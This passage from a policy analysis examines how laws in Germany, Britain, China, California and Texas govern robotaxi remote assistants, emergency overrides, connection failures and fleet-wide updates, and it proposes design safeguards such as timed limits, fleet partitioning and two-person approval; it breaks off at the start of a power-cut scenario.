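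A warrant policy also has no effect when the company contacts the police itself. In July 2026, police in San Mateo, California, detained two 15-year-olds who had allegedly been drinking and firing toy guns from a Waymo. According to the police account reported in *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Neuman, 2026), Waymo's systems detected their behaviour, and the company disabled the car and called the police.

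Waymo could reasonably defend that call. Someone who sees a gun at a car window can't tell it is a toy, and a taxi driver might have called the police too. But a taxi driver doesn't record every trip with cameras and microphones, and can't make the same decision in thousands of cars. Riders have little way of knowing what behaviour will make the company stop the car.

The technical need for recordings cannot justify every use of them. Smith and Wansley propose requiring companies to follow a set procedure before using sensitive data for anything except running and improving their cars. This would cover sharing the data with police or with related companies such as Google. They admit that regulators would find the rule hard to enforce and might have to rely on whistleblowers. A limit on storage would be easier to check, and it would protect people even if a company's policy changed, because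 police could not use a warrant to get recordings that had already been deleted.

### Who decides where the cars may go?

Cities have tried for years to gain more control over robotaxis. The Los Angeles Times editorial *The robotaxi revolution is here* (August 2023) argued that Los Angeles and other cities should be able to regulate them. It described a collision between a Cruise robotaxi and a fire engine in San Francisco, after which the state's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Cruise to halve its fleet. The state could therefore limit the number of cars when it saw a danger.

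Most cities cannot set the rules for robotaxi fleets. Streetsblog SF's *We Must Price and Manage the Curb* (2026) explains that California and other states reserve the regulation of automated vehicles for themselves. City governments can limit the number of rental scooters and demand detailed data about them, but they generally cannot do the same for robotaxis. Josh Naramore of NACTO told Planning Magazine that city officials have few tools, if any, to align robotaxi companies' operations with a city's goals.

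The cities' strongest argument is that they know their streets and deal with the consequences. A school district knows when its pupils board the bus, and a fire department knows which road its engines need. When the Austin school district asked Waymo to avoid its schools at certain hours, the company could refuse. Residents can vote out a mayor who gets such decisions wrong, but they have no vote on a company's service area.

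Companies can reply that city boundaries make poor limits for taxis. Los Angeles County has 88 cities, so one trip can pass through several, and one city's refusal could force a long detour. A city might also use its power to protect local taxi firms from competition. Smith and Wansley oppose limits on fleet size for a related reason. A cap could protect Waymo, already the largest company, because challengers must convince investors that they will be allowed to grow. Smith and Wansley would let any company that passes the state's safety checks enter the market, and would charge every company for the congestion and road wear it causes.

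These positions are compatible with a division of powers in which the state judges whether the cars are safe, while cities set kerb prices and close particular streets at particular times. Companies already restrict where and when their cars drive, so they could follow a city's restrictions without a new kind of technology, but cities would need to publish them in a common format.

Lawmakers have so far reached little agreement on local powers. In January 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed trials that would have needed local communities' approval and excluded New York City. She withdrew the plan in February, according to Vital City. A bill in Congress would override much state regulation and could take away decisions that states and cities still make.

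### Control from abroad

The United States government treats remote control of cars as a danger when a foreign rival could use it. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule banning connected cars that use communications or automated driving software from companies under Chinese or Russian control or jurisdiction. The software ban starts with model year 2027, and a ban on communications hardware follows for model year 2030.

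The government's best argument is the one Zittrain made about regulators in general. A company that can update a car can also stop it or make it record its surroundings, and a government with power over the company may be able to order it to do so. Officials who wait for proof of misuse might not get it until thousands of cars stop at once. Where a car is made matters less than who controls its software. Waymo's fleet includes a minivan made by the Chinese brand Zeekr, but Waymo supplies the software that drives it.

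The rule is weak because it sorts companies by nationality, although American companies have the same technical powers over their cars, and an intruder or an overreaching official could misuse those too. The government could instead have required companies to submit their software for inspection, store data in the United States and get an American body's approval for each update. That would preserve competition, but inspectors can miss a hidden function in millions of lines of code. Since 2021, China has required companies to store important data from cars inside its borders.

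Objections to remote assistants abroad raise the same question on a smaller scale. Senator Markey's office (2026) acknowledges that remote assistants are not inherently unsafe and may be an important backup. The longer delay in communicating with Waymo's staff in the Philippines would matter for remote driving, but it hardly matters when an assistant takes several seconds to answer.

Operators have practical reasons to employ remote assistants in another time zone. Midnight in San Francisco is afternoon in Manila, so an assistant there can answer night-time requests without working through the night. Lower wages are another reason. The remaining objections concern accountability, because American investigators may find it harder to question a witness abroad or to protect recordings viewed there. Waymo's competitors manage without foreign assistants, so employing them is a choice about cost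 and working hours.

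## What does the law require of remote operators and their companies?

German law and the rules of several Chinese cities require a person on duty who can intervene when a driverless vehicle is in trouble. Britain's new system will license a company instead and leave much of the detail to regulations and licence terms. The United States has no federal rule on remote assistants, and states such as California and Texas mainly regulate the companies.

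A law can set a remote operator's tasks and qualifications, require the vehicle to stop safely without the operator's help, or make the company pay when something goes wrong, but few laws do all three.

| Law | Status in late 2026 | Remote person | Vehicle | Company | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, autonomous driving law | In force since July 2021 | A named supervisor with set tasks | Must stop safely by itself | The keeper pays for injuries | How many vehicles one supervisor may cover |
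| Germany, remote driving ordinance | Five-year trial since December 2025 | Counts as the driver | Must stop if the link fails | Needs official approval | Remote assistance, which the 2021 law covers |
| Britain, Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed; government aims for full operation in the second half of 2027 | No direct duties | Must pass a self-driving test | A developer and an operator share responsibility | Remote driving |
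| California, state law and agency rules | In force; new emergency powers since July 2026 | Must be reachable by emergency crews | Needs a voice link | Needs permits and must obey orders to clear an area | Cars that an order cannot reach |
| Texas, 2025 statute and 2026 rules | In force | A contact for emergency crews | Must reach a minimal risk condition | Needs state authorisation | Qualifications of remote staff |
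| China, GB 44721-2026 | Issued; in force from 1 July 2027 | Limits on what remote assistance may do | As safe as a competent, attentive driver | The manufacturer must manage safety throughout | Who the remote staff are |
| Shanghai, testing and demonstration measures | In force from 30 October 2026 to 29 October 2031 | A remote safety officer | Must reduce risk at once after a failure | Must send staff to a stranded car | Most of ordinary commercial service |

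The Chinese entries are based on *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, which describes the rules as of 21 November 2026. Its author compiled it with help from language models and advises readers to check the official texts.

### Who is responsible for a wrong answer?

Suppose a remote assistant wrongly tells a driverless taxi that a school bus's signals are off, as happened in Austin, but this time the taxi drives on and injures a child.

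In Germany, the vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, has to compensate anyone the vehicle injures, even if no one was careless. The law raises the usual limit on compensation for injuries to 10 million euros when the vehicle was driving autonomously. The remote supervisor does not count as the driver but can be liable for their own negligence, so the keeper's insurance must cover them too.

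Britain will divide responsibility between two companies, although one company can fill both roles. The "authorised self-driving entity", normally the developer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. The licensed operator is responsible for detecting and dealing with problems on trips with nobody in charge on board. If the operator's employee gave a wrong answer about a school bus and the developer's ADS acted on it, both companies could be involved. Under a 2018 law, the insurer of a self-driving vehicle pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, so an injured child would not have to wait for the companies to settle the matter.

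Chinese courts would decide compensation under the Civil Code and the Road Traffic Safety Law, as the Supreme People's Court confirmed in guidance of 7 September 2026. The child's family could also claim against the manufacturer or seller if a defect in the vehicle caused the collision.

Responsibility for the traffic violation is a separate matter, and China may soon change who bears it. A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, on which public comment closed on 26 September, would make the manufacturer or importer responsible for violations that occur while the ADS is active. To avoid responsibility, a manufacturer would have to prove that the violation had nothing to do with the automated driving function. This is straightforward if one company builds and runs the taxis. If a taxi company buys them from a carmaker and hires its own assistants, the carmaker would be responsible for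 a mistake by another company's employee. It could hardly prove that its ADS was uninvolved, since the ADS accepted the assistant's answer.

Jiaxing, a city near Shanghai, has followed a different rule since May 2026. Police there take action against the driver or safety officer if her operation of the vehicle led to the violation, and against the vehicle's owner or manager if the ADS caused it. It is unclear whether an assistant who only answered a question operated the vehicle, so either part of the rule could apply to her case.

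Texas treats the owner of the automated driving system as the operator of a driverless vehicle under traffic law. California police long could not ticket a car with nobody in it, but since July 2026 they have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, which must report it to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The notice carries no automatic fine, but the DMV can consider it when deciding whether to restrict the company's permit. In both states, compensation for the child would depend mainly on ordinary injury law, under which her family might sue the operating company, the manufacturer or both.

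### May someone drive the car from an office?

Germany has separate rules for remote assistance and remote driving. Under the 2021 law, the supervisor can approve a manoeuvre or switch off the automated driving function, but does not steer. Since 1 December 2025, a separate ordinance has allowed companies like Vay to drive vehicles remotely with no one in them, in approved areas and for a five-year trial period. The remote operator is then legally the driver, with a driver's duties and liability.

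Under the British Act, a vehicle travels autonomously only if no individual is controlling it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention in the driving. This makes it hard to present remote driving as automation. A taxi would fall outside the definition if an employee watched it with her finger on a stop button, but not if she only waited for requests. The Act does not set up a licensing system for remote driving. In 2023 the Law Commission advised the government to prohibit remote driving from beyond line of sight without a safety driver in the vehicle until such a system was in place.

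Texas law defines a human operator as a person inside the vehicle, so remote drivers have no clear place in it.

Several Chinese cities go further and require the company to be able to take control remotely. Chongqing's law, in force since 1 November 2026, includes takeover through a cloud platform in the work of a safety officer. Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, requires an onboard or remote officer who can take control of its driverless delivery and security vehicles. Jiangmen allows remotely supervised commercial pilots only for vehicles that have taken part in a remote driving demonstration.

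The draft measures from the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization would have required any car without a safety officer on board to have both remote assistance and remote control. If the ADS failed or the car left its operational design domain (ODD), the car would have had to be able to accept commands from the remote platform.

The new national standard, GB 44721-2026, is compatible with the city's rules, although it appears to conflict with them. Internet Info Agency's *China Unveils First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the June 2026 draft, which requires a Level 4 system to manage risk without relying on remote assistance for the dynamic driving task. The ADS has to get the car out of danger by itself, and the city's rules call for someone who can move the car afterwards. A company that complied only with the national standard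 could have a taxi that stops safely but then blocks the road until a mechanic arrives.

### What must the remote person be able to do?

German law gives the most exact description of the remote supervisor's job. The supervisor assesses manoeuvres the vehicle proposes and decides whether to approve them. The supervisor also switches off the automated driving function if the vehicle signals that this is necessary, responds to warnings about the vehicle's condition, and contacts the passengers when the vehicle has stopped in a minimal risk condition.

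For example, if a vehicle can get past a broken-down lorry only by crossing a solid line, it must stop, propose the manoeuvre and send the supervisor enough data to judge it. The law also requires the vehicle to be able to drive without the supervisor's constant attention, so one supervisor can cover several vehicles.

The accompanying ordinance, as the government issued it in 2022, set high qualifications: a degree or a state-certified technician's qualification in a field such as vehicle or electrical engineering, plus training from the manufacturer. Waymo's assistants in the Philippines need a driving licence, a clean record and good English. An engineer may better understand a warning about a failing sensor, but answering the school bus question in Austin required careful looking and knowledge of traffic law.

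Shanghai's consultation draft put more weight on driving experience. It required remote safety officers to be licensed for the type of vehicle, to know the test area, and to have more than three years' driving experience as well as experience of operating an ADS remotely. They also had to be below retirement age and have a contract with the applicant or operator. They could not have a record of drink- or drug-driving or have been responsible for a crash that killed or seriously injured someone. The draft did not specify where they had to work.

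Chinese rules often treat remote supervision as a substitute for a person in the vehicle. The Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) require trained staff on board passenger and freight vehicles, with an exception for driverless taxis. Huzhou's law, in force since July 2026, allows the officer to be in the vehicle or remote. The officer must be able to watch the vehicle and its surroundings and respond to failures, crashes and road restrictions, which is a broader duty than a Waymo assistant has.

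The British Act requires the operator itself to be of good repute, in good financial standing and capable of doing the work competently and safely. It leaves the qualifications of remote staff to regulations and licence conditions, so the government can change the staffing rules without another Act. But Parliament has not settled how many people an operator needs or whether they may work abroad. American companies can follow the industry's voluntary AVSC guidance on training.

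### What must happen when the connection fails?

German law requires an autonomous vehicle to put itself into a minimal risk condition if its radio link breaks or an intruder gains access to that link. The law defines this condition as a stop in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on. The manufacturer must also show that the link is secure enough for autonomous driving, and report any tampering it discovers to the authorities.

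China's national standard covers similar topics, but its drafts give more detail on remote assistance than published accounts of the final version do. Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation*, an American law firm's analysis based on a machine translation of the spring draft, describes an appendix on Level 4 systems that would restrict remote staff's role in the dynamic driving task. They could help with situations the system could not handle, such as collisions, malfunctions and passengers' requests. Manufacturers would have to monitor the communications and manage the exchange of information with remote assistants.

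The June draft reportedly required the ADS to use its onboard systems to handle a lost connection. TechNode confirms that the final text covers remote assistance but does not report the conditions. The industry ministry and the press mostly describe the final standard's rules on driving performance, user warnings and testing, so their accounts do not establish whether it kept the June wording on lost connections.

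Even if it did, the rule would not immediately apply to many cars already on the road. The standard takes effect on 1 July 2027 for new models seeking approval, but under the June draft, models already approved would have until 1 August 2028 to comply. A robotaxi that reacts to a lost connection as Baidu's apparently did in Wuhan could therefore remain lawful under the national standard for well over a year, unless a city or the manufacturer acts first.

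Under Shanghai's measures, if a driverless car in a test or demonstration breaks down, leaves its operational design domain or cannot continue driving, it must immediately reduce the risk, for instance by stopping safely. The remote safety officer then helps or takes emergency measures. If the car still cannot move, the company must send someone to the scene within 15 minutes of the failure.

The consultation draft had allowed two hours, about as long as one passenger's ordeal in Wuhan lasted. The final limit of 15 minutes is much stricter, but it appears to apply to when staff set out, not when they arrive. It is also hard to meet in a mass breakdown. If 100 cars stopped at once and a company had ten crews, each needing 20 minutes to reach and move a car, only ten cars would have someone on the way within 15 minutes. Crews would set out for the last ten cars three hours after the breakdown.

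Shanghai also requires each car to send data continuously to a public platform. If the data stops or becomes abnormal, the company must suspend the activity until it has dealt with the problem. The platform lets officials notice a failure without relying on the company. But a fault in the reporting system could take a car out of service even when its cameras, brakes and link to the remote officer are working. The company needs a way to end such trips gradually, or the rule could cause many cars to stop at once.

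### Can the police or fire brigade clear an area?

California gives emergency officials the clearest power to order a fleet away from an area. Since July 2026, an official has been able to send a company an emergency geofencing message marking an area on the map. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area. In the example of the burning block of flats, the fire brigade could use such a message instead of relying on someone in the company's office to notice the stationary taxi.

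Companies must also maintain a telephone line for emergency officials, and each car needs a voice link so that a firefighter beside it can talk to remote staff. The DMV's revised rules give companies 30 seconds to answer calls from emergency officials, which requires enough staff to handle the many calls that come in at once during a power cut or an earthquake.

The order cannot reach a car that has lost its connection, and a car already stuck behind a fire engine may be unable to leave. The two-minute deadline is for giving the order, so cars may take longer to leave. The law therefore speeds up central control but still relies on onboard software to find a way out.

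Officials could also use this power during a protest if the situation qualified as an emergency. In Los Angeles in June 2025, Waymo decided how far to withdraw its cars, but an emergency official could now require a withdrawal.

The DMV can also restrict companies through their permits, a slower and broader power that it used to bar Waymo from motorways in November 2026. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether companies may carry passengers and under what conditions, and it asks them for passenger safety plans and regular data.

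Texas tightened its rules in 2026 after robotaxis blocked emergency crews. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) describes requirements for licences, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets. The rules build on a 2025 statute that requires a company's plan to explain how crews can contact its support staff and remove a vehicle from the road. The state can suspend or restrict a company's authorisation if its vehicles endanger the public. Cities cannot impose their own rules, so Austin still has to persuade the state or the company to act.

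British local authorities will have more influence over taxi services. Before the government permits an automated service that resembles a taxi or minicab, it must obtain the consent of the local taxi licensing authority and consult emergency services and traffic authorities. This gives a city a say in whether robotaxis may operate there, but no direct way to clear them from a particular street.

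The Chinese rules rely more on communication between police and vehicles. EVMagz reported that a draft of the national standard required Level 4 vehicles to yield to emergency services and be able to communicate with law enforcement. Shanghai's consultation draft required driverless cars to receive emergency instructions from traffic police. It also included tests of whether they could detect priority vehicles or recognise a traffic officer. If a car can correctly interpret instructions given directly by an officer, the officer may need less help from the control centre.

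### What must companies record and report?

After a serious event in Shanghai, a company must suspend the activity, report the event within 24 hours, and then submit an analysis within five days. Serious events include any injury or death, any crash that sets off an airbag, and incidents with a major social impact. Pingshan, a district of Shenzhen, requires a first crash report within 12 hours, or within one hour for certain serious outcomes.

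A federal order requires American companies to report serious crashes involving an ADS to NHTSA, generally within five days. The order covers only crashes, so companies don't have to report a remote assistant's wrong answer that leads to no collision, such as the one in Austin, unless NHTSA requests it separately, as it did when it opened its school bus investigation.

Germany comes closest to requiring the figures that seven American companies refused to give Senator Markey. The vehicle's keeper must store the number and times of manoeuvres that the supervisor approved, the commands sent to the vehicle from outside, and the delay and bandwidth of its connection. The keeper must give this data to the federal motor transport authority on request. The records cover approvals and interventions, so they would not show every question an assistant answers. The duty to keep them does not give the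 public access to them.

Tianjin has proposed counting critical interventions before it allows commercial pilots. Its draft assessment, which was open for consultation until October 2026, also covers test mileage, the share of driving done by the ADS, crash rates and emergency response. A company could lose its favourable assessment for supplying false information. The intervention rate would help officials judge whether the cars can work without constant help, but measuring it would add to the incentive to suppress requests for help.

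Chinese courts can order manufacturers, operators and others who hold the data to hand over true and complete records needed to establish the cause of a crash. A mandatory standard for onboard data recorders took effect on 1 January 2026. Some local rules are more specific. Yantai requires low-speed driverless vehicles to record from at least 90 seconds before a crash or system failure until 30 seconds after it, and to keep the recordings for at least a year. A recording of that length would probably include any question the vehicle sent to a remote assistant before a collision and the assistant's answer, if such messages are recorded.

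### Who checks changes to the whole fleet?

Laws about remote assistants do little to prevent a faulty update from reaching every vehicle. In China, inspectors will review the manufacturer's safety organisation and documents, and an outside laboratory will test the system in simulation, on a closed course and on the road, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*. Officials must approve a new model before the manufacturer can sell it.

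The duties continue after the sale. According to *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving* (Xiao and Ge, 2026), the required safety management covers wireless updates, supplier risks and accident response, and regulators can review it periodically. Since July 2026, a separate mandatory standard for software updates has applied to vehicle types newly seeking approval.

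In Shanghai, officials must approve each software update before a company installs it during demonstration operation. In the earlier stages, a company can use a lighter procedure if an update does not substantially alter the software's architecture, add an automated driving function or change the ODD. The Waymo release behind the school bus recall might have qualified as a minor update under such a rule, because it only changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. The size of a change is a poor guide to its danger, so officials would have to ask which driving situations it could affect.

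The draft traffic law would add a test of whether each new model obeys traffic rules. Authorities could also suspend or ban the use of a dangerous automated driving function and order a recall. The nine articles on automated driving, as *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* summarises them, place duties mainly on manufacturers and importers and do not define the work of remote staff.

Sidley contrasts this with the American system, in which manufacturers certify their own vehicles and no official approves a model in advance. The firm also criticises the Chinese draft for using words such as "reasonable" and "appropriate" without defining them, which leaves much to the approving official's judgement. It found more detailed requirements for Level 3 systems than for Level 4, although a Level 4 vehicle may have nobody on board to take over. Precise rules are easier to test, but hard to write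 for every situation a driverless taxi may meet.

### What the United Nations rules add

The United Nations forum adopted two regulations in June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, including most of Europe and Japan. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a different agreement, whose members include the United States and China. It takes legal effect only when a country puts it into national law. China's industry ministry says that GB 44721-2026 fully covers the core technical requirements of the global regulation.

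Both instruments are about the ADS and the manufacturer's case that it is safe. They do not license remote assistants or limit how many vehicles one person may cover, so countries that adopt them will still need their own rules on staffing. For remote support, the most relevant question is how much outside information an ADS can use while still performing the driving task itself.

A revised guidance document before the forum in November 2026 addresses part of this question. It interprets the requirement that the ADS perform the dynamic driving task in "real time", and allows the ADS to combine sensor data with contextual information such as maps. An assistant's statement that a street is closed resembles map data. Telling the ADS whether a bus's lights are flashing now is closer to the driving task, because the ADS would normally have to determine that from its own sensors. The guidance is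 not binding and still needs final adoption.

The text of the instruments may change too. China, the European Union, Japan, Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia jointly asked in November for permission to prepare amendments. They plan a first set of draft proposals by January 2028 and a final set by January 2029.

### Is there an American federal rule?

No federal standard specifies how remote assistants must work, what qualifications they need or how quickly their connection must respond. NHTSA can investigate a safety defect and demand a recall, including one for software, but it normally acts after a problem has appeared. According to Sidley, the head of NHTSA has said the agency is working towards "truly objective performance requirements" for automated vehicles. Such a requirement could limit how long a vehicle waits in a traffic lane for a remote assistant's answer, but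 it would be harder to write one for whether the answer was careful enough.

In March 2026, Senator Markey was still writing his promised bill "to impose strong, enforceable regulations", according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

State permits are only a partial solution, because remote assistants can work outside the state where the car is driving. An assistant in Michigan can answer a request from a car in Texas, and one in Manila can do the same for a car in California. Each state can set conditions for cars on its own roads, but a company that serves several states from one assistance centre would have to meet every state's conditions. A federal rule could set one standard for training, connection delays and records of wrong answers. If it also overrode stricter state rules, as some companies would prefer, California could lose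 powers that it gained only in July.

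## How can self-driving and central oversight be combined?

A driverless car should make every decision that cannot wait more than a few seconds. People should advise it on situations it cannot interpret, and the control centre should set limits in advance. Waymo and other companies already work roughly this way, but the details determine what happens when the connection, the staff or the central software fails.

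The car itself brakes for a pedestrian because a remote operator could not react in time. A remote assistant interprets an odd arrangement of cones because people are better at guessing what the road crew meant, and a stationary car can usually wait a few seconds for an answer. The control centre closes a flooded road to the fleet because it can learn of the flood before any car gets there. A car that has stored the closure will still avoid the road if the centre later goes offline.

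Orders that restrict a car need different safeguards from orders that release it. Shi and colleagues describe a category called "remote intervention", which includes both starting a safe stop and releasing a vehicle to drive on. One authorised person should be able to make a car stop, provided the car chooses a safe place to do so. An order to drive on should take effect only if the car's own checks find no problem with it.

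### Which advice may a car refuse?

A car should refuse a path if its sensors show someone on it or about to step onto it. But sensors can be wrong too. In *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements*, Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues (2024) describe a car that stops in a one-way street because bad weather makes it detect an object that isn't there. If the car always relies on its own detection, it will refuse correct advice and keep blocking the street.

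One remedy is "perception modification", in which the operator corrects the car's picture of its surroundings, for instance by deleting an object it has falsely detected. The car then plans its own path. But the operator might delete a real object by mistake.

Whether the car can refuse an instruction should therefore depend on how strong its sensor evidence is. If camera, lidar and radar all detect something solid, the car should stay where it is, whatever the remote assistant tells it. If only one of them does, the assistant could be allowed to discount the object, and the car could pass at walking pace while it keeps checking.

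When the car has no good evidence of its own, as with the school bus signals in Austin, the safeguard has to come from the remote staff, for example by having a second person confirm the first person's judgment.

Advice also goes out of date. Each reply should include the time of the picture the assistant was looking at, so the car can discard the reply if the scene has changed since.

A car that rejects a remote assistant's recommendation should report why, because an assistant who doesn't know the reason can only guess at another path. After a second rejection, the car's request for help should go to a remote driver or a field crew. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith speculates that the cars in San Francisco may have rejected everything the assistants recommended, though Waymo instead blames a backlog of requests.

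### Should the remote person advise or drive?

Hans and Walter propose choosing between remote assistance and remote driving by examining the operational design domain (ODD) in six layers, taken from PEGASUS, a German research project on testing automated vehicles. The layers are the road, its signs and signals, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, weather and visibility, and digital information including network coverage. For each layer, a company lists the situations its automated driving system (ADS) can't handle and asks which kind of help would resolve them.

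Hans and Walter apply the method to a driverless lorry that travels between depots, mostly by motorway. Brecht and colleagues instead asked eight specialists to rate six ways of helping a car in five city scenes, shown as videos and written descriptions. The two studies agree on several points but differ on moving traffic.

| Situation | Hans and Walter, motorway lorry | Brecht and colleagues, city car |
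|---|---|---|
| Long stretch without usable lane markings | Remote driving | Remote driving for longer distances |
| Roadworks | Remote driving | Almost even, with remote driving that includes a collision check in first place |
| Moving traffic | The ADS must handle nearly all of it | Remote driving for a left turn across busy oncoming traffic |
| Bad weather | Remote driving in poor visibility, assistance for choosing another route | Assistance when the weather causes a false detection |
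| Weak network | Assistance | Assistance |

The disagreement about moving traffic comes partly from timing. Hans and Walter argue that there is usually too little time to hand over to a remote driver. In the left-turn scene, the car is already waiting at the junction, so the remote driver has time to take over, but she must still judge a gap from delayed video. With a 500 ms delay, a car approaching at 50 km/h is seven metres closer by the time her command takes effect. A route without that left turn would often be better, and the dispatch program can provide one.

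Neither study settles the choice by experiment. Hans and Walter reason from a single use case and do not consider the law. Like Hans, several of Brecht's specialists came from teleoperation companies. The driving tests that Brecht and colleagues review are more limited but support part of the ranking. Operators had fewer collisions when software checked their steering and braking than when they controlled the car directly. In another test, correcting the car's perception was less mentally demanding than driving the car.

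Brecht and colleagues recommend combining three methods. Operators would correct the car's perception where that is enough. Otherwise, they would choose between paths the car suggests or, if that doesn't work either, drive the car remotely with a collision check. A robotaxi company using this approach would normally assist its cars and drive them remotely only in exceptional cases. But the collision check can react to an object that isn't there, so the remote driver also needs a way to correct the car's perception.

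Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, would allow both kinds of help only where the car could still bring itself to a minimal risk condition without a connection. Otherwise, if a car asked for help at roadworks its ADS couldn't handle and the connection failed halfway through, the same ADS would have to find a safe place to stop among the workers.

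Brettin, Hans and colleagues propose a separate on-board system used only to bring the vehicle to a safe stop. It could work in more places than the ADS because it doesn't have to complete the trip. However, a company could no longer use remote staff to extend its service to every street the ADS can't manage. They illustrate the idea with an example and do not report a road test.

### Limits with an expiry time

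The centre should send each limit with an area, a reason, a start time and an expiry time, and the car should store all four. California's emergency closures already work partly this way. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, a company must direct its fleet to avoid an area for the period the emergency official sets, including any extension.

A car that loses its connection can miss an extension to a road closure. If the fire brigade closes a street until 8 pm and later extends the closure to 10 pm, a car that went offline at 7:30 could turn into the street at 8:01. To prevent this, a car that has been offline should treat a recent closure as still in force for some time after it expires. This may cause an unnecessary detour, but it reduces the risk of blocking a fire engine.

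A permission, such as permission to use motorways, should lapse if the car can't renew it. A short lifetime lets the company withdraw permission quickly even from cars it can't reach, but it also makes the fleet more dependent on the server. If permissions last an hour and cars renew them every 15 minutes, every car can get through a server failure of up to 45 minutes. If permissions last only five minutes, a five-minute failure would force every car off the motorway.

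Messages also need serial numbers so that a delayed older order can't replace a newer one.

### What should a car do when the connection fails?

Stopping immediately when the connection fails is a poor general rule, even in a town. Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, simulated a remotely driven car that brakes to a standstill when it loses its connection. They took about 186,000 starting scenes from drone recordings of vehicles following one another on a straight city road. They used two models of the driver behind, which produced rear-end collisions in the following shares of scenes.

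| Reaction time of the driver behind | Front car brakes at 3.41 m/s² | Front car brakes half as hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 8–9% | 1% |
| 1.5 seconds | 27–47% | 6–7% |
| 2 seconds | 49–73% | 19–35% |

These figures are not crash rates for real traffic, because many of the scenes are successive moments from the same pair of vehicles and the simulation does not include how often a connection fails while someone is following closely. They still show that a sudden stop in a lane can be dangerous and that gentler braking helps the driver behind. But gentler braking also doubles the stopping distance at 50 km/h, from 28 to 56 metres, so the car must be able to see and steer for longer.

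A car with a working ADS doesn't have to stop as soon as it loses its connection. Zhang, cited by Brettin and colleagues, proposes that a disconnected vehicle should stop, pull over or drive on depending on how long the connection has been lost. Colwell and colleagues developed a similar idea for cars with damaged sensors, which would keep driving in a smaller set of conditions. The table combines the two ideas, and its times are only examples.

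| Condition | Response |
|---|---|
| Connection slow or unsteady | The ADS keeps driving and avoids places where it often needs help. A remotely driven car slows down. |
| No connection for up to two minutes | The ADS continues normally under its stored limits, since the car may only be in a tunnel. |
| No connection for two to ten minutes | The car leaves the motorway at the next exit, keeps to familiar streets and accepts no new trip. |
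| No connection for more than ten minutes | The car finishes the trip if it is nearly over. Otherwise it parks off the traffic lanes where the passenger can get out safely. |
| Connection lost and the ADS or its sensors failing | The fallback system stops the car as soon as it can do so safely, in the lane only if there is no alternative. |

If the delay hovers around one of these thresholds, the car could switch back and forth between responses. Brettin and colleagues give the example of a 250 ms limit. A designer can prevent this by using two thresholds. The car might slow down when the delay exceeds 250 ms but speed up again only after the delay has stayed below 200 ms for a minute.

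Smith has argued for four years that SAE International should set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. He thinks a system that pauses in a traffic lane to wait for help, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3 instead of Level 4.

### Dividing the fleet

A company with 3,000 cars could divide them into six groups of 500, each with its own servers, settings and update schedule. A server failure or a bad setting would then affect only 500 cars. Every district should have cars from all six groups, so that if one group stops, the other five can collect stranded passengers and the 500 stationary cars are not all in one neighbourhood.

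The groups must be separate in practice, because six servers in one building can all fail in the same power cut, and all six groups can receive the same faulty map. Staged release limits the early damage from a bad update, but once the release is complete, every car has the same software. Keeping one group on the previous version for a few more weeks would leave some cars unaffected by a fault that appears late. But if the new version corrects a known danger, those cars should get it too or stay off the roads where the danger arises.

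Two people should have to approve any command that reaches more than one group of cars and installs software, widens a service area or removes a restriction. Before approving, each should see the expected effect, such as "412 cars will be able to enter this area". One person should be able to order the whole fleet to park, but two should have to approve putting the cars back on the road.

A log should record every request, answer, refusal and fleet-wide command, and who approved each one. To make later changes detectable, the company can store each entry with a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from that entry and the one before it. If the company gives the latest fingerprint to a regulator every day, it can't alter an older entry without producing a fingerprint that differs from the regulator's copy. The fingerprints don't prove that the original entries were complete, so inspectors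 also need to compare the log with recordings from the cars.

Cruise's collision in San Francisco shows why outsiders need direct access to crash footage. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the state revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused a video of the collision before the part where its car dragged a pedestrian.

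### Reserve staff and people on the street

A company can train staff who normally do other jobs, such as passenger support, to help as remote assistants in an emergency, rather than keep enough assistants on duty for the worst hour of the year. California DMV's *Adopted Regulatory Text* applies the state's qualification and training requirements to remote drivers and assistants for commercially deployed cars, so these backup staff need proper preparation.

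Adding staff helps less if the software sends them requests in the wrong order. Smith has seen poor systems for sorting and reassigning requests across the industry, and points out that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. If one car is stuck behind another, answering the rear car's request is useless until the front car moves. The queue should therefore account for which cars are blocking others, and prioritise any car in the way of an ambulance.

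Field crews and emergency services need a way to move a car without relying on the mobile network. California requires companies to give first responders access to a manual override, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. To deter thieves, the override could limit the car to walking pace and record each use. The ADS must also stay switched off until the person moving the car has finished, or the car might drive away while a firefighter is leaning through the door.

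### A city-wide power cut

Suppose the power fails at 5 pm on a winter evening and the traffic lights at 300 junctions go dark. A company has 800 cars in the area and 70 assistants on duty.

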